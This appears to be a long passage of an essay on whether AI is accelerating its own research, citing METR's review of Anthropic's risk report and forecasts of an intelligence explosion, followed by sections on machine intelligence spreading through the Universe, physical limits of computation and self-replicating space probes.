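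So models are probably improving faster, but AI may not be the cause. Progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that three of its four measures of capability accelerated when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. On the other three, reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as the older kind. That speedup came from a new way of training and running models, and did not require AI to do the research.

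METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Beyond that, the public mostly cannot check whether AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a fair reason.

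METR does not seem to have found what it expected. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR was surprised, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has investigated AI incidents with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lorica (2026) lists the same limitations in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considers the central finding significant. That seems right, because it would take several errors in the same direction to eliminate the whole effect, although the figure of two could easily be wrong.

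### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. This definition comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

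In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above two plausible. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

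In its first securities filing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that it already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy accepts an expectation as sufficient, but the announcement is therefore partly a forecast and not a second measurement confirming METR's.

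### Is the speed-up feeding itself?

A doubled pace alone is not enough to show feedback, because a one-time improvement in researchers' tools could also raise the rate of progress and leave it there. Evidence of feedback would be a further rise in the rate as the models improve, but METR's data cover too short a period and are too noisy to reveal one.

Cotra has an indirect argument that there must be a lot of feedback already. It goes in three steps:

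1. Capabilities grow through better software and through more training compute. Suppose that each contributes one unit of growth a year, making two. To double the total to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software progress must triple. If software contributed twice as much as compute to begin with, it must speed up 2.5 times.
2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Speeding up software two to three times therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
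3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so just holding the new pace requires more labour as time goes on. Cotra's rough guess for today is about tenfold.

Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is much better than having ten times the staff. Cotra finds it striking that Anthropic employees informally report a similar gain, of twelve times. The match is less impressive given how badly people judge their own productivity. The estimate of ten also depends on squaring an uncertain number. If AI had made software progress only 1.5 times faster, step 2 would give a factor of 2.25.

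If ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to keep contributing more to sustain the faster pace, so each month that the pace lasts is modest evidence of feedback. Companies also use each new model in their own research almost at once, which strengthens the case. The speed-up therefore probably feeds itself to some extent, but nobody has published a direct measurement of how strongly.

### Does the feedback outpace diminishing returns?

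Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to boost AI research for progress to accelerate with no new chips or people. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's capability index. They assume that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. A 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, which works out at roughly 15 per cent per point.

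They then compared that with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' labour is only part of research effort, so the real gain per point should be lower. On this estimate, the feedback falls well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

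But the estimate is an average over more than a year, and the effect per point is probably rising. The 15 per cent threshold also depends on r, the returns to research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues took to be 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Using those values in the same calculation lowers the threshold to between 8 and 13 per cent. The two teams measure research effort differently, so this is only a rough comparison, but it is reason to have little confidence in a firm "not yet".

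The estimates of r are very uncertain. The 90 per cent credible intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

Chan and colleagues used the central estimates to forecast that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The calculation uses the two powers in Jones's equation, λ and β, whose ratio is r. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency therefore raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. A tenfold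 pace needs about 8.5 doublings, which the team rounded up to nine. These would take 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6 and so on, for a total of 17 months.

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are doubtful. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.75, as in the earlier worked example, and r stays the same, then β is 0.54 and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. The tenfold pace then arrives after about 30 months instead of 17, which would still be very fast by ordinary standards.

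Chan and colleagues list most of the other problems with the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which is a crude measure. Their data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from better or more plentiful chips, which would make r too high. The estimates also omit some gains, such as improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Finally, existing estimates measure how cheaply a company can train a model, but the number of AI systems it can put to work on research depends on how cheaply it can run them.

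The forecast may also be too cautious because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes expert-level AI that costs no more to run than today's models. If such a workforce became available all at once, the pace could jump before the first of the nine doublings began, unless something else held it back.

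### What could hold it back

The most serious possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Twenty million researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs.

According to Chan and colleagues, software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to get bigger as the best models do. Better algorithms don't remove this limit by themselves, because they make the experiments and the final model more efficient by the same proportion. The evidence on whether experiments have to grow is mixed. The transformer's gains are fairly small at small scale and become large only in bigger models, so a small test would have understated its value. However, researchers already predict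 the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might become better at this than people are. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with an equation in which capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms increase capability only while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until training compute increases. Real progress is surely less rigid, but past improvements in algorithms seem to have helped large models more than small ones.

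Data might run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, models get around this by attempting problems and learning from whether the attempt worked. This partly works for AI research, since an agent can change some code and see whether a model trains faster. It works much less well in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow. A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make an intelligence explosion uneven across fields than to prevent one.

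Tasks that resist automation are harder to assess, because nobody knows which ones they are. If a tenth of research work stays at human speed, even infinitely fast AI on the rest can make the whole only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for this reason. An AI might be very good at tuning the low-level code that runs on chips, but if that code is already 50 per cent efficient, tuning can at most double its efficiency. Progress then stalls until AI learns to help with something else, such as the basic design of models, where testing an idea is expensive.

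Tom Davidson and three economists showed in 2026 that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such obstacles in principle. Their result is mathematical and rests on very little data. METR's interviews are more informative about the present. AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

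Training time is the most obvious obstacle, because a new generation of models takes at least as long as its training run, which is three months or more. The ninth doubling in the forecast by Chan and colleagues takes about two weeks, so by then most improvements would have to come from something other than new training runs as long as today's. The team found no direct evidence of how much this would slow progress, and they left it out of the calculation.

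METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is better evidence than any of the models, because METR looked at a real company's plans and data. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, and it covers only a year. A limit on experiments might not slow progress until later, when AI has sped up everything else.

### The sceptics and the forecasters

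In September 2026 the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam published *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, and the question is fair. A speed-up of 1.4 times across all developers is good for AI companies, but it is nothing like an explosion and could come from another change in training methods. The doubling at Anthropic is more dramatic, but it rests on one company's index and a lot of evidence that nobody else can see. Anyone who expects self-improvement to transform the world should be able to say what its early stages would look like and how they would differ from what we see now.

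The early stages of an intelligence explosion might look exactly like current AI progress. Growth curves that run away are nearly identical at first to those that don't, so the lack of an explosion so far is evidence against an early, sudden one but little evidence about whether one will happen in 2028.

In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they do not assume that this will end in superintelligence, and they think that people and organizations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. METR's doubling is about tasks that a computer can check, so it does not refute their view.

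Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which progress can accelerate in the skills that improve AI software but not in the skills that most of the economy pays for. A system that became superhuman at AI research, mathematics and computer security would still matter enormously, even if it remained mediocre at running a business. It might also discover a way for AI to learn open-ended tasks faster. The chasm is a good reason to doubt that an explosion in benchmark scores would quickly change everything else, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the explosion will happen.

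Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is sceptical of short timelines, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Yet in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI Researchers Debate What We Should Do Next* (2026), a debate held in late November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, has instead come to expect superintelligence sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The Avalanche That Hit Math Is Coming for AI Development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. That progress is decent evidence about AI research, which has many checkable parts, but results are easier to check in mathematics than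 in almost any other subject. Kapoor and colleagues dispute the jump from such checkable work to every field by 2030.

Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (software efficiency multiplied by training compute) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. Some participants seem to have understood the definition differently from the organizers. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

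AI has advanced quickly since Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, though they disagreed about what would happen once AI could do the research alone. Four described progress by the length of the tasks AI could complete, from one or two hours at the time to 40 hours or more in the future. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos Preview could beat human researchers on some optimization problems even when the humans had 40 hours.

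The length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if this continues, AI will handle research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, according to Chan and colleagues. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures for research led by Claude and projected nearly full automation by the end of 2027. His projection assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. If Anthropic gave Claude the easiest jobs first, growth in Claude's share should slow, and a few more months of data would begin to show this.

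## Why do some expect the Universe's intelligence to become machine intelligence?

Some writers expect that machines will eventually do nearly all the thinking in the Universe. Most of them could accept that today's AI research might stall, because a delay of a few centuries hardly matters on the time scales they have in mind.

### Machine descendants and six epochs

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose growth equations appeared earlier, predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* a "postbiological" world in which our own artificial offspring had pushed us aside, and he thought people could take pride in them. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) expected increasingly intelligent machines to settle space, because human bodies are poorly suited to most places beyond Earth and machines have already travelled much farther than people. He predicted that once the machines ran out of unclaimed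 matter, they could get ahead only by making better use of what they had, so they would pack computing into it ever more tightly. Eventually, all activity in the settled part of the Universe would be part of some meaningful computation.

He estimated that 10¹⁵ bits could store a human mind, and that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much. A city of a million people would then need 10²⁴ bits. If machines could store one bit in every hundred atoms, the solar system's 10⁵⁶ atoms could hold 10³⁰ such cities. But nearly all of those atoms are in the Sun, so the machines would have to take it apart first.

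People could copy their minds into this world, but Moravec expected them to do badly there. A copied person would need a simulated body and would have to turn every piece of data into something familiar to look at, while the AIs handled the data directly. To keep up, the person would give up the body and then replace one mental process after another with programs bought from the AIs, until eventually nothing human remained.

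Moravec's 1993 essay *The Age of Robots* describes how the move into space might begin. Voters on Earth strictly regulate robot companies and live off the taxes those companies pay. People who want to turn themselves into machines without limit must give up their legal rights and leave Earth, with a severance payment. Companies move their research into space, where it is cheaper, and some of these outposts outlive the firms that founded them. Nobody enforces Earth's laws there, so the emigrants redesign themselves as they like, and their neighbours are likely to eat any that fall behind.

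This story depends mainly on competition, as Hanson's argument about the frontier did, and it also fails if the minds manage to coordinate. Moravec also wanted law-abiding robot companies to defend Earth against the emigrants, but it is hard to see how they could do so for long if the emigrants' intelligence grows as freely as he expected.

Kurzweil reached a similar future from a pattern he saw in history. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divided the past and future into six epochs according to where information is stored and processed:

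1. Physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology, with information in DNA.
3. Brains, with information in patterns of nerve activity.
4. Technology, with information in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of human technology with human intelligence, which begins with the Singularity.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up", when intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy to compute as well as possible.

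Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to build the next, as when DNA led to brains and brains led to computers. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, while Moravec expected machines to replace them. These predictions are closer than they sound, because Kurzweil also thought that by 2100 the non-biological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind, so the biological part would contribute very little.

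His evidence is a chart on which the gaps between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, get steadily shorter. When critics charged that he had picked convenient events, he combined fifteen lists compiled by other people. But those people all lived recently and knew recent history in the most detail, so their lists would tend to have more events near the present even if change had been steady. And a trend on one planet, even a real one, can't show that anything will ever cross the space between galaxies.

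### The timing argument

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, considered minds anywhere in the Universe, not just those descended from us. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003), he suggested that we may already live in a "postbiological universe", where most intelligence is no longer biological. He based this on three premises: other civilisations could be billions of years old, technological civilisations can last much longer than a century, and cultural change eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological minds.

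The first premise, from astronomy, is that Sun-like stars with rocky planets could have formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence then took five billion years to evolve, about as long as it took on Earth, the first minds would have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. In our Galaxy, intelligence could be four or five billion years old.

A civilisation with radio may not stay biological for long. Seth Shostak, an astronomer who searches for signals from other civilisations, wrote in Caltech's alumni magazine that humans will probably build thinking machines within two centuries of inventing radio. Humans had radio by about 1900 and a computer by 1945, and *Electronic E.T.* quotes him as saying that it "doesn't matter" whether AI takes until 2100 or 2250. The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote in The Conversation that life around an older star could have had a head start of a billion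 years, while our technological civilisation goes back a few thousand years at most and may have only a century or two left before machines overtake it. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls this the "short window observation".

Dick calculated that if a civilisation stays biological for about a thousand years and its machine successors last a billion, only one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time. The argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, because the proportion would be nearly the same if a civilisation took 900 years of slow, steady work to build its first thinking machine.

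### How much of the argument survives testing?

The argument assumes that thinking machines are possible. Smithsonian Magazine notes that some scientists believe a machine can become only as smart as its designers. This is not true in general, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess and its programmers could not have. Dick replied that a billion years is a long time to solve the problem, but more time helps only if the problem can be solved.

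Machine civilisations could outnumber biological ones even if few biological civilisations survive long enough to build them. For example, a thousand civilisations might arise at random times and each spend 300 years with radio. If ten of them then build machines that last 100 million years and the rest die out, the machine civilisations exist for a billion years in total and the biological ones for only 300,000. At a typical moment, more than 99.9 per cent of the civilisations in existence would be machines.

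Persistence matters much more. If the machines in this example also died out after 300 years, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the total. Shostak expects them to last because they can be repaired indefinitely, according to *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010). Dick added that they could tolerate vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures. That could help them survive an asteroid or comet impact large enough to bring down a civilisation, which he cites estimates might happen on Earth every 300,000 years. But being repairable would not prevent a war between machines, or give them a reason to carry on for a hundred million years. The oldest electronic computers date from about eighty years ago, and all of them have needed people to maintain them.

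The most doubtful assumption is that no civilisation declines to build such machines. If ten more of the thousand civilisations banned them and also lasted 100 million years, biological and machine civilisations would be about equally common. Dick ruled this out with his Intelligence Principle, which holds that any society able to increase its intelligence will do so, or endanger itself by failing to. That is plausible for a planet of rival states, for the reasons Vinge gave, but a united civilisation with no neighbours could keep a ban without losing ground to competitors. Dick admitted that there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution and that his conclusion lacks the certainty of "rigorous deduction".

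So the timing argument gives good reason to think that most *old* minds would be machines, if machines last and few biological civilisations do, but it doesn't show whether any old minds exist.

### How much thinking does physics allow?

In Scientific American, Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested that brains like ours may already be near their limits, and that electronic computers don't share those limits. Computers do have other limits, but they are extremely far from reaching them.

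One limit concerns erasing information. A bit might hold 0 or 1, but after erasure it holds 0 either way. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this has a minimum cost. The physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains the reason. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so the lost difference has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, as heat. The minimum energy is

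E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins (K), which count up from absolute zero. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could therefore power at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second at that temperature.

Nobody knows how many erasures a thought takes, so dividing this figure by that number gives only a rough estimate of how many people the Sun could support. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson used body heat to estimate that a moment of consciousness takes 10²³ bits, since a person gives off about 200 watts and such a moment lasts about a second. At that rate, the Sun could support about 10²⁴ people. Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations a second. If each calculation erased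 one bit, the Sun could support between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ people. The highest of these estimates is ten million times the lowest.

Even the highest of these figures might be too low. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps. It saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then retraces its steps, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. It still has to erase bits to correct errors and to reuse full memory, but a thought doesn't require any particular number of erasures. Today's chips, however, use far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum.

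Cooling the computers helps less than you would expect from the formula. A joule is enough for ten times as many erasures at 30 K as at 300 K. But a surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so radiating the Sun's full output would take ten thousand times the area.

Lloyd also calculated a limit on computing speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so its limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If the kilogram fills one litre, it can store about 10³¹ bits.

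Nobody is likely to build this computer. All of its matter would have to turn into energy, and its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with roughly one bit per atom, could perform only 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Kurzweil's figure for a "cold" one-kilogram computer is a hundred times higher.

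### Could thought go on for ever?

Stars burn out, so a civilisation that wants to last must eventually live on stored energy. Dyson asked in 1979 whether a finite store could sustain life forever. He assumed that consciousness depends on a brain's structure, not its material. He also assumed that a creature redesigned to run at half the temperature would live at half the speed and feel exactly the same.

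At half the temperature, then, a creature has half as many thoughts per year but uses a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. But the power a creature uses falls with the square of its temperature, while the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it can't radiate its waste heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate for longer and longer stretches while its radiators keep working.

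In his example, temperature and the fraction of time spent awake both fall in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the Universe. The rate of experience then falls as t^(−3/4), slowly enough for total experience to grow without limit. Power use falls as t^(−9/8), just fast enough for the total energy used to stay finite. Ord's theorem about generation times depends on the same border between finite and infinite sums. Thoughts become so sparse that the amount of life lived doubles only when the Universe is sixteen times as old.

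Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity could live for ever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules. He equated this with the Sun's total output over eight hours, though the true figure is nearer four and a half. He also worried that a finite number of atoms can hold only a finite number of digital bits, so immortals would have to keep forgetting, which seemed to him to make immortality hardly worthwhile. He suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which future astronomers could measure ever more precisely.

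Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that the plan fails if the expansion of the Universe keeps accelerating. Such a Universe has a horizon beyond which nothing can reach us, and the horizon gives off very faint radiation at a constant temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Keeping anything colder than that would require a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

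Krauss and Starkman thought Dyson's plan would fail in any expanding Universe. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock, and every alarm clock eventually breaks, with nobody awake to repair it. Reversible computing doesn't solve the problem either, because a finite machine that never erases anything can only repeat the same states, and they did not consider that living.

Dyson replied that analog computers, which work with continuous quantities instead of bits, could avoid some of these objections. But he accepted that life could not last for ever if the Universe's expansion keeps accelerating, according to *The Beginning and the End* (2013) by the philosopher Clément Vidal. Nobody knows whether it will, because the nature of dark energy, the presumed cause, is unknown. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009), by the science writer Rüdiger Vaas, surveys the competing models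 and finds that life eventually dies out in most of them.

The dispute is about whether life can last forever, but even if it can't, it would still have plenty of time. Krauss and Starkman thought there was enough energy for creatures with metabolisms like ours to exist for more than 10⁵⁰ years, though matter might decay first.

### Should a civilisation sleep until the Universe is colder?

A patient civilisation might prefer to wait until the Universe is colder, when erasing information would take less energy. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) proposed that advanced civilisations gather resources early and then "aestivate", or sleep through the hot season, and that this could explain why we see none of them. The radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K and will cool to the temperature of the horizon in about 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's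 formula, each joule will then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A machine mind could switch itself off in the meantime and experience no delay. However, all members of the civilisation would have to agree to wait, and they would have to protect their stores from anyone who was awake.

Bennett, who had worked out reversible computing, joined Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel to challenge the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to erase a bit when the heat goes into surroundings at temperature T, but a civilisation can put its heat somewhere other than the sky. For example, an engine running between a hot rock and a cold rock can power the erasures and leave the waste heat in the cold rock. This works until the rocks reach the same temperature, and the number of erasures depends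 only on how different their temperatures were at the start. In general, erasing one bit of data uses one bit of negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from complete disorder, whatever the temperature of the sky.

Waiting helps a civilisation only after it has taken control of all the matter in reach and used up every difference within it. The only difference left is then the one in temperature between its matter and the cooling sky. The number of erasures this allows is proportional to x − 1 − ln x, where x is how many times hotter the matter is than the sky. The expression equals 6.7 when x is 10 and 992 when x is 1,000, so waiting for the sky to cool from a tenth to a thousandth of the matter's temperature allows about 148 times as many erasures. A civilisation that used each small drop in temperature as it came would gain almost nothing from later cooling.

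The rebuttal seems right. A civilisation could think now, using the differences it already has, and still get the later bonus, so it would have no reason to sleep. It would even have a reason to hurry, since stars that nobody controls are constantly wasting negentropy. But this assumes machines that leak almost no heat, and Bennett and colleagues doubted that the bonus would survive in a more realistic model of the far future.

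### Will the Universe "wake up"?

Known physics allows much of what Kurzweil predicts. Ordinary matter could do vastly more computing than it does now, and no known law prevents machines from rearranging it. In his book's *Epilogue*, he estimated that a Universe saturated with intelligence could perform about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second.

But machines from Earth can't saturate the Universe, because its expansion is accelerating and most galaxies are already out of reach for anything slower than light. Kurzweil admitted that beating the speed of light is "highly speculative", yet still wrote that intelligence would fill the Universe, quickly or slowly.

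Machines that did spread to distant regions could not stay in contact with each other. Krauss and Starkman calculated that in a little over two trillion years, light from everything beyond our local supercluster of galaxies will be too stretched for anyone to detect. This would leave many isolated civilisations, and it would be odd to describe them as one Universe waking up. Kurzweil also hoped that a future intelligence might pass any finite limit by creating and colonizing other universes, but he called this speculative.

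It is also unclear how much computing the Universe would have to do to count as awake. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, notes that all physical systems register information merely by existing, and that on one interpretation particles perform operations whenever they interact. On that view the Universe has been computing since it began, though no one supposes that it was awake. Waking must therefore require a particular kind of computation. We cannot tell from physics which kind, if any, comes with experience, or whether superintelligent machines would want to turn galaxies into computers.

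Tipler's "Omega Point" theory predicts that the Universe will stop expanding and collapse, and that intelligent life will steer the collapse so that it is uneven. The resulting differences in temperature would supply unlimited energy, so life could think infinitely many thoughts before the end. Tipler expected it to use some of that capacity to resurrect the dead. Dyson had calculated in 1979 that life in a collapsing Universe would need infinite energy for even a finite number of thoughts, but he assumed an even collapse. A more serious problem is that the theory requires a collapse, and in 1998, four years after Tipler published his book on it, astronomers discovered that the Universe's expansion is accelerating.

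## Could machine minds physically spread through the Universe?

Sending a separate spacecraft from Earth to every star in the Galaxy would take at least 100 billion launches. A von Neumann probe would need only one launch from Earth, because it builds copies of itself from materials it finds and sends them onward. Whether machine minds could spread far beyond the Solar System therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can build such a probe and whether it would still work on arrival.

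### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s, von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself from a finite plan. The difficulty was that a plan for the whole machine would have to include a description of the plan itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) divides von Neumann's "universal constructor" into four parts: a factory that turns raw material into finished parts and assembles them, a copier, a controller, and a set of instructions that describes only the other three, so it doesn't have to describe itself.

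The controller uses the instructions twice. First it follows them to make the factory build a second factory, copier and controller. Then it has the copier duplicate the instructions for the new machine. Because the copier doesn't interpret the instructions, they don't have to describe themselves. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

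Von Neumann used an imaginary machine on a grid of squares to show that a machine could, in principle, copy itself. The simplest form of his design is a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of instructions 150,000 squares long, according to *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980). The design did not show how to build a real machine. In von Neumann's other version, a robot builds its copy from a stockroom of finished parts, but a spacecraft would have to make every part from rock, ice and gas.

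### Freitas's design

Freitas tried to work out what that would involve by enlarging Daedalus, a British design for an uncrewed starship, so that it could carry a factory and stop at its destination. The enlarged ship would weigh 10.7 million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel. It would accelerate for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coast for 43 years toward Barnard's star, about six light-years away, and take another four years to slow down.

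There the probe lands a 443-tonne "seed" on a small moon of a giant planet. The seed takes 500 years to build a 346,000-tonne factory, which takes another 500 years to build one new probe. The first copy therefore takes 1,000 years, though later writers often give the figure as 500. His companion paper, *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, uses the same schedule, with a further copy every 500 years after the first.

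The seed spends half the time on a factory because it would need 390,000 years to build a probe without one. While the seed is building more of itself, it grows by 1.3 per cent a year and doubles in mass about every 52 years. If it kept growing for 1,000 years instead of 500, the factory could make three probes every two years. A NASA working group found the same advantage for a factory on the Moon. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the group calculated that a 100-ton factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it could not copy itself.

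The factory uses 13 kinds of robot. They dig up 60 billion tonnes of ore, while about 21 balloon-borne plants collect fuel from the giant planet's atmosphere. The electronics are the hardest part to make, because chip-making machines produce little for their weight. Making the factory's computers in time would have taken machines heavier than the whole seed. Freitas avoided this by having half of the equipment only multiply for the first 267 years, before switching to electronics.

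### Deciding without help

Getting an answer from home would take 12 years at Barnard's star and five million years in the nearest large galaxy, so the craft has to operate on its own. The computers in Freitas's design choose a suitable moon from a distance, map its ores, schedule a thousand years of construction, inspect the results, and deal with unforeseen breakdowns.

Von Neumann's machine could follow a fixed list of instructions to build a known product from known materials, but no two moons have the same ores in the same places. AI would let the machine adapt to these differences. Ellery wants the craft to reason, plan and form hypotheses, and doubts that neural networks alone can do this. His example is a robot arm that has learned to move on Earth. The equations for controlling it in weightlessness have the same form, with a few numbers changed, but a network that has learned only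 from examples must be retrained. This problem looks solvable, since engineers already train robots in simulations that vary the physical conditions, and they could vary gravity too.

AI might matter even more before launch, when the probe is being designed. Freitas estimated most of his probe's masses by scaling up those of Daedalus, because he lacked the 10,000 hours of skilled work that a proper design study would take. If as many AI systems can do research as some forecasters expect, such a study would require little human labor.

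### Eternity in six hours

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains the best-known calculation of how far such craft could go. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to send a replicator to every galaxy that a craft could still reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated.

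Armstrong and Sandberg call the self-copying payload the replicator, and the whole craft, rocket included, the probe. Their replicator weighs 30 grams. A small seed can produce a large structure, as when a one-gram acorn grows into an oak, which is in effect a solar-powered factory for making more acorns. The instructions for building it would add almost no weight. Freitas estimated that describing his probe and factory would take about nine trillion bits, which would weigh about ten billionths of a gram at the density of DNA. Armstrong and Sandberg used 500 tonnes as an upper limit for the replicator, rounded up from the mass of Freitas's seed.

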